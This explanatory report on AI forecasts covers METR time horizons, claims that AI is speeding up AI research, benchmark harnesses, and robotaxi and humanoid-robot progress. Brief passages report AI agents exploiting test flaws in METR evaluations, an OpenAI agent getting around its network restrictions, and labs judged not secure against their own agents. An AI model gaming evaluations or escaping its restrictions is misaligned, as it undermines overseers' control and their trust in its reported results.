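Three working weeks is about 120 hours, nearly 40 times the 3.1 hours METR measured in May. A newer model from the team implied a horizon of about a year for a world moving at the scenario's speed. Better AI systems have come out since May, but METR's tasks are too short to show whether any of them can reliably do three weeks of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to its September announcement, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 35% of those lasting four to eight. If success falls as tasks get longer, the agents' 80% time horizon on this work, meaning the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is under two hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have relied too much on well-defined tasks that a computer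 can grade, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

But the same agents had managed only 23% and 13% in March, so they were improving quickly. Naam also used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable detail. According to Anthropic's revised prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September. Dario Amodei had predicted that this share would be reached a year sooner, by September 2025. Neither figure measures how long an agent can work without help.

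The estimate of uplift comes from METR's 11-week review of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, which explains why Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7 times.

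METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold speedup covers all AI progress, while the scenario's 1.9 covers only software research. If half of ordinary progress comes from software and half from growth in computing power, which AI hasn't yet accelerated, software research would have to run 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7. But METR thought the overall speedup could be as low as 1.3, which would put the software speedup at 1.6, below the scenario's claim.

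According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Employees polled put the figure much higher, reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

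#### Politics and security

The scenario did worse on politics. By August there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects, although the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months, close to the predicted six. The team said its biggest error was predicting that public concern about AI would rise, because the poll it had chosen showed no increase. It had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by August, but that month it judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure even against their own AI agents.

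### How the team's own dates have moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median dates of Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for AGI, here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
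| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Both medians moved later over the rest of 2025. Lifland attributed his change that July to errors in the team's model and to a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down.

The forecast dates had been moving later, but in 2026 they moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose. The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again.

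In November, all the team's forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

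METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, so the new dates depend heavily on one partly redacted review of one company. If METR is right, the team's most aggressive model in August failed badly, because it had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November. The team then tried several simpler extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When it kept only the runs of its full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

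The forecasts now assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the team wants companies to do so. A pause would make the actual dates later, but that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong.

#### The reported move to 2034

At the start of 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his predicted date. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) repeats *The Guardian*'s version, in which his date for superintelligence moved to 2034. The AI Futures Project identified two errors behind such reports. Reporters had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a date from a new model set to median values. They had also mistaken the dates on the project's website, which were based on Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's.

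Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030. The reports were right that he had come to expect AGI later, but they exaggerated the change.

### Whether a detailed story is too persuasive

Gary Marcus has called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction", HotNews.ro reports. A more specific objection is that added details make a story seem more plausible but less likely to be true. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people thought a woman was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A story with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has about a 1% chance of being entirely right.

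In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are useful even when each is improbable. His co-authors add that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. The grades support them, because the team found that it had overestimated early uplift and underestimated revenue, which it could do only because it had written down numbers.

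Grading the story doesn't protect people who read it before it is graded. Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. Probabilities beside the main events would have helped them without making the story harder to grade.

The early grades are also weaker evidence for the scenario's ending than they seem. A sceptic who expected no takeoff could still have predicted unreliable agents and growing sales in 2025. If the sceptic gave those events an 80% chance and Kokotajlo's team gave them 90%, the fact that they happened favours the team's view by only nine to eight. AI's effect on the speed of research is a better test because the two sides disagree about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered prizes for rival scenarios, and grading those against the same events would show which early successes distinguish *AI 2027* from them.

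A story built by choosing the most likely next step each time also tends to run too fast, because a step can be delayed by much more than it can be hurried. If a story has ten steps that each most often take two months but average three, it will last 20 months, while real events will take about 30, moving at 0.67 times the story's pace. *AI 2027* may be partly subject to this bias, since the team wrote it one period at a time, although the team says 2027 was also its most likely year overall. Even readers who trust the team behind a new scenario written this way have reason to expect its events to come later than the story says.

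## Measured trends in AI capability and how far they can be extended

Forecasters can also extend a measured trend instead of relying on a narrative. The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon. Extending it gives a date when AI could do tasks that take a person a month, but that date moves by about a year depending on how far back the forecaster starts the trend. Most of the tasks used to measure the time horizon are also too easy for the newest models.

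### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) measures task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with doing each one. METR first times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. If several people finish a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt. If nobody finishes, a researcher estimates the time.

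An AI model then tries each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the task's length. In the version that METR (2026) sets out in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the chance *p* that a model completes a task of length *t* is equivalent to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

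When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, give a β of about 0.84. On that curve, the model has a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 12% chance of completing one that takes a working month.

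According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every task. Task lengths are based on the time a capable person who is new to the project would need. Someone who already knows the code could be much faster.

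| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

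The first five rows come from the January 2026 release of METR (2026), *Time Horizon 1.1*. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The later figure for Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours, is at the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

### From 16 hours to a working month

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or about 3.4 doublings. The calculation in the table starts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview. The table also includes the calculation for an 80% success rate, where going from 3.1 hours to a working month takes 5.7 doublings.

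| Source of the growth rate | Time per doubling | A working month at 50% | A working month at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months (January 2027) | 17 months (August 2027) |
| Anthropic's estimate | 4 months | 13.5 months (May 2027) | 23 months (February 2028) |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 15 months (June 2027) | 25 months (April 2028) |
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 22 months (January 2028) | 37 months (April 2029) |

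Changing the starting year alone moves the 50% date by a year and the 80% date by 20 months. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, more than 20 researchers reported tentative extrapolations in a September 2026 paper in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028, near the middle of this range.

The slowest rate already looks too slow. Ajeya Cotra calculates in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos Preview was already at 16 hours or more in March.

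The fastest rate may be an overestimate for a different reason. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Time horizons could therefore rise quickly through that range without models improving much, and the fit since 2024 includes models that passed through it. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, both beyond that range, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. This comparison uses only two models, but it suggests a doubling time nearer four months than three.

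None of these dates forecasts when AI will do a month of a professional's work. Naam notes that an expert in a field might finish METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. If so, AI would need another 3.3 doublings to match a month of the expert's work, which would nearly double the wait.

### Why the series no longer works as a clock

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. No task in the set takes more than 30 hours, so a working month is over five times as long as any of them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a working month.

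Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the estimated horizon substantially. When METR recalculated the result for Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published cut the same model's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because those tasks included a few machine learning problems on which it did very well.

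The estimates of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of its researchers' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than estimated, because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

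Errors in human task times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If every human time were twice too long, correcting them would halve every model's horizon but leave the doubling time the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, which could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

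Cheating creates a problem that longer tasks won't solve. In June 2026 METR got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, completing four honestly and three by cheating, and failing three. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the graders discard those attempts. Each rule is defensible, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the work honestly.

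METR no longer relies on a single number. In September METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days on five difficult tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a limited budget. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add in the rest of the title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

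### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that come without instructions. When the non-profit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. At the same "high" reasoning setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at less than half the cost.

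With the Standard harness, Astra scored lower at the "low" reasoning setting (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%). A company that tested only one setting could have badly misjudged its model.

The Standard score is the right one for a trend across companies, because every model is tested under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score better indicates what a customer could get from Astra with OpenAI's own tools. A chart that switched from one to the other would show a 37-point jump even though the model hadn't changed.

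Neither score means that AI can handle every problem outside the test. ARC Prize points out that its puzzles have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A test can't support a long trend if models' scores on it rise from almost zero to nearly full marks in six months. The Epoch Capabilities Index links old tests to new ones by estimating each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can place a new model on the scale even if that model never took the older tests.

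The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives rates of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index and 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This agrees with the four-month estimate but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR tested.

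A more basic objection is that a point on the index may not always represent the same amount of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares AI measures with temperature, where one degree is the same amount of heat everywhere on the scale, and argues that no measure of AI has this property. If that is right, a straight line on the index is evidence that the score will rise about 15 points in the next year, but it can't show whether AI will improve as much as it did the year before.

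### Test scores and finished work

In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The best models at the time already had horizons of an hour or more, so a model with a long horizon did not necessarily help programmers work faster.

The trial is out of date because it predates most of today's coding agents, but repeating it has become difficult. A fair comparison needs programmers who will do some of their work without AI, and those who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to do so. METR (2026) has also begun to estimate time savings from transcripts of agents' work, though this requires guessing how long the programmer would have taken alone.

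OpenAI's records of its own research are a better guide to current agents. Fitting METR's formula to the two success rates OpenAI published gives a rough time horizon for real work. The calculation uses 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
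| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the rate on METR's tests, but it was still far below the 16 hours METR had measured in the spring. The 80% horizon barely moved, so an optimist and a sceptic could draw opposite conclusions from the same four percentages. The 80% figure is the least certain because it describes tasks much shorter than those in the data, but Naam reaches a similar value (16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google) by his own method.

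A task's length is a poor predictor of success here because the kind of work matters so much. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Researchers may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could make progress look faster or slower than it was.

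OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, this implies that 60% of the team with agents would produce as much as the whole team without them, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The trade was hypothetical, but respondents had to weigh the agents against something else. The implied gain is much smaller than the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls.

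### The case for acceleration and the case against

The main evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is METR's review of Anthropic, which reports a 1.9-fold rise in the growth rate of benchmark scores. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the rise. It also saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae notes that METR changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in its conclusion.

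The result surprised experts. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Another forecast was also too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the length of tasks Astra can do without writing out its reasoning at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same team had expected seven minutes by 2028.

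Anthropic's own figures had been below a doubling, with a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its document for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR also disagreed in part with the company's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

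One reason for doubt is that METR's own estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Naam argues that Anthropic gained speed partly by catching up with its rivals. The public index supports him, because its top score has risen only slightly faster than Epoch AI's longer trend.

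Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster progress. Their finding can be consistent with METR's view of training compute, since a company can also spend more on staff, data and small experiments. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

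The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Choices about what to research are harder to check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. OpenAI's researchers say humans came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

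AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the evidence that the industry as a whole has doubled its pace is weak. If every leading laboratory had doubled its pace a year ago and released its models promptly, the public index should have risen by about 28 points since then, but it rose by only 16.

The most dramatic trend is in Anthropic's research automation index, which measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. It would reach 90% around the end of 2027 if it kept growing by the same number of points each month, or around February 2027 if it followed an S-shaped curve, as the adoption of new technologies often does. Two data points aren't enough to tell which path it is following, and the remaining research may be the hardest to hand over.

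Feedback matters more the further one extends a trend, so a trend that is good enough for next year's forecast can be nearly useless for the year after. Suppose the time horizon now doubles in four months, and AI's help with research makes each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month after 12 months, instead of the 13.5 it would take at a constant doubling time. If new ideas become harder to find and each doubling takes 10% longer, it gets there after about 15. Ten doublings would bring the horizon to about eight working years, and would take 26 months if doublings speed up but 64 if they slow down.

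### What a pause does to a trend

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent got around its network restrictions, the company paused training and most tool-using work by its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A two-week pause reduces progress by about a sixth of a doubling even at the fastest rate, which is too little to see on a chart. A longer pause can mislead forecasters. If AI improves at four months per doubling but stops for three months of a year, it completes 2.25 doublings instead of three. Someone who fits a line through the whole year will conclude that each doubling takes 5.3 months, and will predict that AI will reach tasks a working month long in 18 months instead of 13.5. If work resumes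 at the old pace, the pause should delay every later milestone by only three months.

Public charts plot models by release date, so a company that pauses releases but not training will seem to slow down and then leap forward. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, so the public series skips GPT-6.1. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

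A pause in the *use* of AI could set a trend back for longer. If agents now do a large share of research, taking them away would slow work on the next model even if people keep working. Such a pause could also test the acceleration claim, since a laboratory that barely slowed down without its agents can't have depended on them much.

OpenAI has proposed that companies publish how well their models predict text during pretraining, the first stage of training, to monitor the pace of progress. This record would help outsiders tell whether a company had stopped training models or had only stopped releasing them.

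### Four indicators

The thresholds below are far enough above the latest values that ordinary noise is unlikely to reach them.

| Indicator | Latest value | Threshold | Who measures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | At least 16 hours (March 2026, older tasks) | 167 hours, with the whole confidence interval above 80 | METR |
| Success on real research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% (October 2026) | 80% | OpenAI |
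| AI-designed evaluations that METR's staff find useful | None (November 2026) | Half | METR |
| Rise in the top Epoch Capabilities Index score over 12 months | About 16 points | 28 points | Epoch AI |

If the time horizon reaches its threshold by mid-2027, the faster growth rates will have held. OpenAI could reach 80% by giving its agents easier work, so its figure needs a breakdown by type of task. The index can miss an acceleration that exists only in unreleased models. Useful evaluations would be the most surprising of the four results, because they require judgement that AI has so far lacked. Companies also can't easily use automatic marking to train AI for them.

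## Robots and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented precedent for predictions about robots, because company leaders have been predicting when they would arrive for more than a decade and the cars now carry paying passengers. They arrived years later than promised and still depend on remote staff. Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started producing its Optimus robot, but it doesn't expect to deliver any to other companies until about the end of 2027.

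### A decade of promised dates

Elon Musk has predicted full autonomy for Tesla's cars almost every year since 2015. At first he put it two or three years away, but from 2019 he usually expected it by the end of the same year. Hiltzik, in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, recalls that carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms such as Uber were still predicting in 2017 that self-driving cars would be available by 2022. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, tracks 20 predictions made by executives in that period. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true.

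| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, October 2015 | A Tesla capable of full autonomy | About 2018 | Missed |
| Musk, October 2016 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without touching the controls | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Executives, by 2017 | 20 predictions about self-driving cars | 18 due by the end of 2025 | None met, by Brooks's count |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Missed |
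| Waymo, for 2025 | Service in Austin and Atlanta | End of 2025 | Met |
| Musk, January 2025 | Paid, unsupervised rides in Austin | June 2025 | Rides began on time, but with a safety monitor in the car |
| Musk, April 2025 | Millions of Teslas driving fully autonomously | Second half of 2026 | Almost certainly missed |
| Musk, July 2025 | Driverless rides for about half the US population | End of 2025 | Missed |
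| Waymo, for 2026 | Service in five more cities | End of 2026 | Exceeded |
| Musk, January 2026 | Robotaxis in dozens of major cities | End of 2026 | Almost certainly missed, with eight areas in November |

Musk often added that regulators might cause delays, but regulation can't explain every miss. Tesla didn't need permission to run a driverless service for the drive to New York, because a person could have sat behind the wheel. In 2015 Musk expected full autonomy in about three years. Tesla first carried passengers without an employee in the car in January 2026, a little over ten years later, and only in Austin.

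Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, made promises that were easier to keep, because it already ran a driverless service and only had to say where it would open next. Its record is a reason to trust an operator's plans for the coming year, but not predictions of when a machine that doesn't exist yet will arrive.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo now operates in 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024 (UA.News, *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). It is still expanding quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October expansion that took about a week.

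The number of cities Waymo serves depends on how a city is defined. When Waymo launched service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Herger adds that Waymo keeps the exact size of its fleet secret. Brooks cites an outside estimate of about 1,800 cars in August 2025, and the fleet has grown since.

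Waymo's self-driving cars have a good safety record. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. At intersections, they had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance.

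These are Waymo's own figures, though it compares them with police data. They imply about 180 injury crashes, too many for luck to explain the difference. Deaths are harder to assess. American drivers have a little more than one fatality per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of human driving would normally involve only three or four deaths.

California publishes more detail than other states. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week there in September. This was a record, but only 8% above the April peak. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was using cars to prepare new areas. If the share of empty miles stays this high,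 adding cars will raise costs faster than revenue.

#### What the remote staff do

When a Waymo car needs help deciding what to do, it sends images to remote workers, who confirm its plan or tell it where to go but don't steer. Brooks wrote in January that this was believed to happen every few miles. The California data suggest a much lower rate. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, which is one every 206 miles, or about four per 100 rides. The two figures may not be comparable, since a car could also request help without stopping.

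The California total averages about 73 stops an hour. If each took five minutes, six people on duty at a time could handle the average load. But the load can rise suddenly, as it did on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and many requested human confirmation first. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

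Waymo responded by updating its software so that its cars would act more decisively in a power cut. The alternative was to pay for enough staff to cover a rare emergency. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open, a cost that a taxi with a driver doesn't have.

#### Tesla and Zoox

By November, Tesla was running cars without an employee on board in eight areas of Texas and Florida. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had safety drivers. In October it had 811 vehicles authorised for driverless use in Texas. More than half were Cybercabs, which have two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Federal regulators are auditing Tesla's claim that the Cybercab meets safety standards.

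Tesla reported nearly 2 million unsupervised miles in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Another October count was 3.3 million miles, a distance Waymo drives in about six days. But Tesla's total had grown eightfold in a quarter, so the gap could narrow.

Amazon's Zoox, which is smaller than Waymo, began charging for rides in Las Vegas in August 2026. Its vehicles have no steering wheel.

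### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and formerly directed MIT's AI laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. He expected some events by a given year, others "no earlier than" a given year, and others not in his lifetime, by which he meant not before 2050.

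Only an event that happens too soon can refute a "no earlier than" prediction, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by naming only remote dates. Brooks avoids this by marking himself down when events come much later than his dates. He predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. The share was under 8.5% for the first nine months of 2025, so the prediction is safe as worded, but he says he was "way too optimistic". He judges that his predictions as a whole held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

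That verdict depends partly on how he grades Waymo. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", about eight years early. He still declined to mark the prediction wrong because people help the cars remotely and because the cars choose less convenient stopping places than human drivers do and, he says, rarely drop him right at his house.

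His objection about remote staff has some basis, because in 2018 a "self-driving car" meant one that needed no human input after someone gave it a destination. But his prediction compared the service with Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis, and a passenger whose car needs help on about one ride in 25 would probably call it driverless. His point about stopping places is stronger, since the prediction specified arbitrary ones. On an ordinary reading, his prediction was mostly wrong.

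Under a more lenient definition, some of the executives' failed predictions would count as having come true, but only after their deadlines.

Some of Brooks's newer judgements have also proved too pessimistic. He wrote in January that only Waymo and Zoox mattered in the United States, and that Tesla was years from realistically deploying a taxi without a steering wheel. Tesla's Cybercabs began carrying paying passengers in Austin eight months later. He expected Waymo to reach the ten cities it had promised for 2026, and it reached 15.

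Brooks's prediction that driverless taxi services won't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028 still looks likely to hold. Waymo would have to more than triple its number of markets in 2027 to disprove it. He has been more accurate than the executives about when self-driving cars would arrive, but he seems to have underestimated how fast they could spread once they worked.

### Humanoid robots built, sold and put to work

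Companies can build robots long before anyone pays for the robots' work, so production figures alone are weak evidence of progress. Tesla's announcements show how long that gap can be.

| Stage | Optimus in late 2026 | Tesla's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Built | Several hundred a week in September, according to one report | 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 |
| Delivered to outside buyers | None | From about the end of 2027 |
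| Doing paid work | None disclosed | Dangerous, repetitive and round-the-clock jobs for other companies |

The September figure comes from Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, who relays a report that the hands break and suppliers can't keep up. Tesla has published no production figures, and 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (roughly, "Optimus starts production, but Musk cools expectations for humanoids"), notes that it gave no order or revenue figures either. Tesla's shareholder letter lists the Fremont factory as in an "initial ramp", and the company hasn't announced a price, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

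If Tesla was building 400 robots a week in September, it would have to multiply output by 50 in 15 months to reach 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, doubling it about every 11 weeks. Musk warned investors that growth would be slow at first. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can hold up the whole production line. 易 reports that the hands are the hardest part to make, because they need custom gears and have to last.

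Tesla's first Optimus robots won't do productive work. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes a plan for 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks and supply training data. At 400 a week, Tesla would need six months to a year to build that many, so its output could rise for months while none of the robots earns money.

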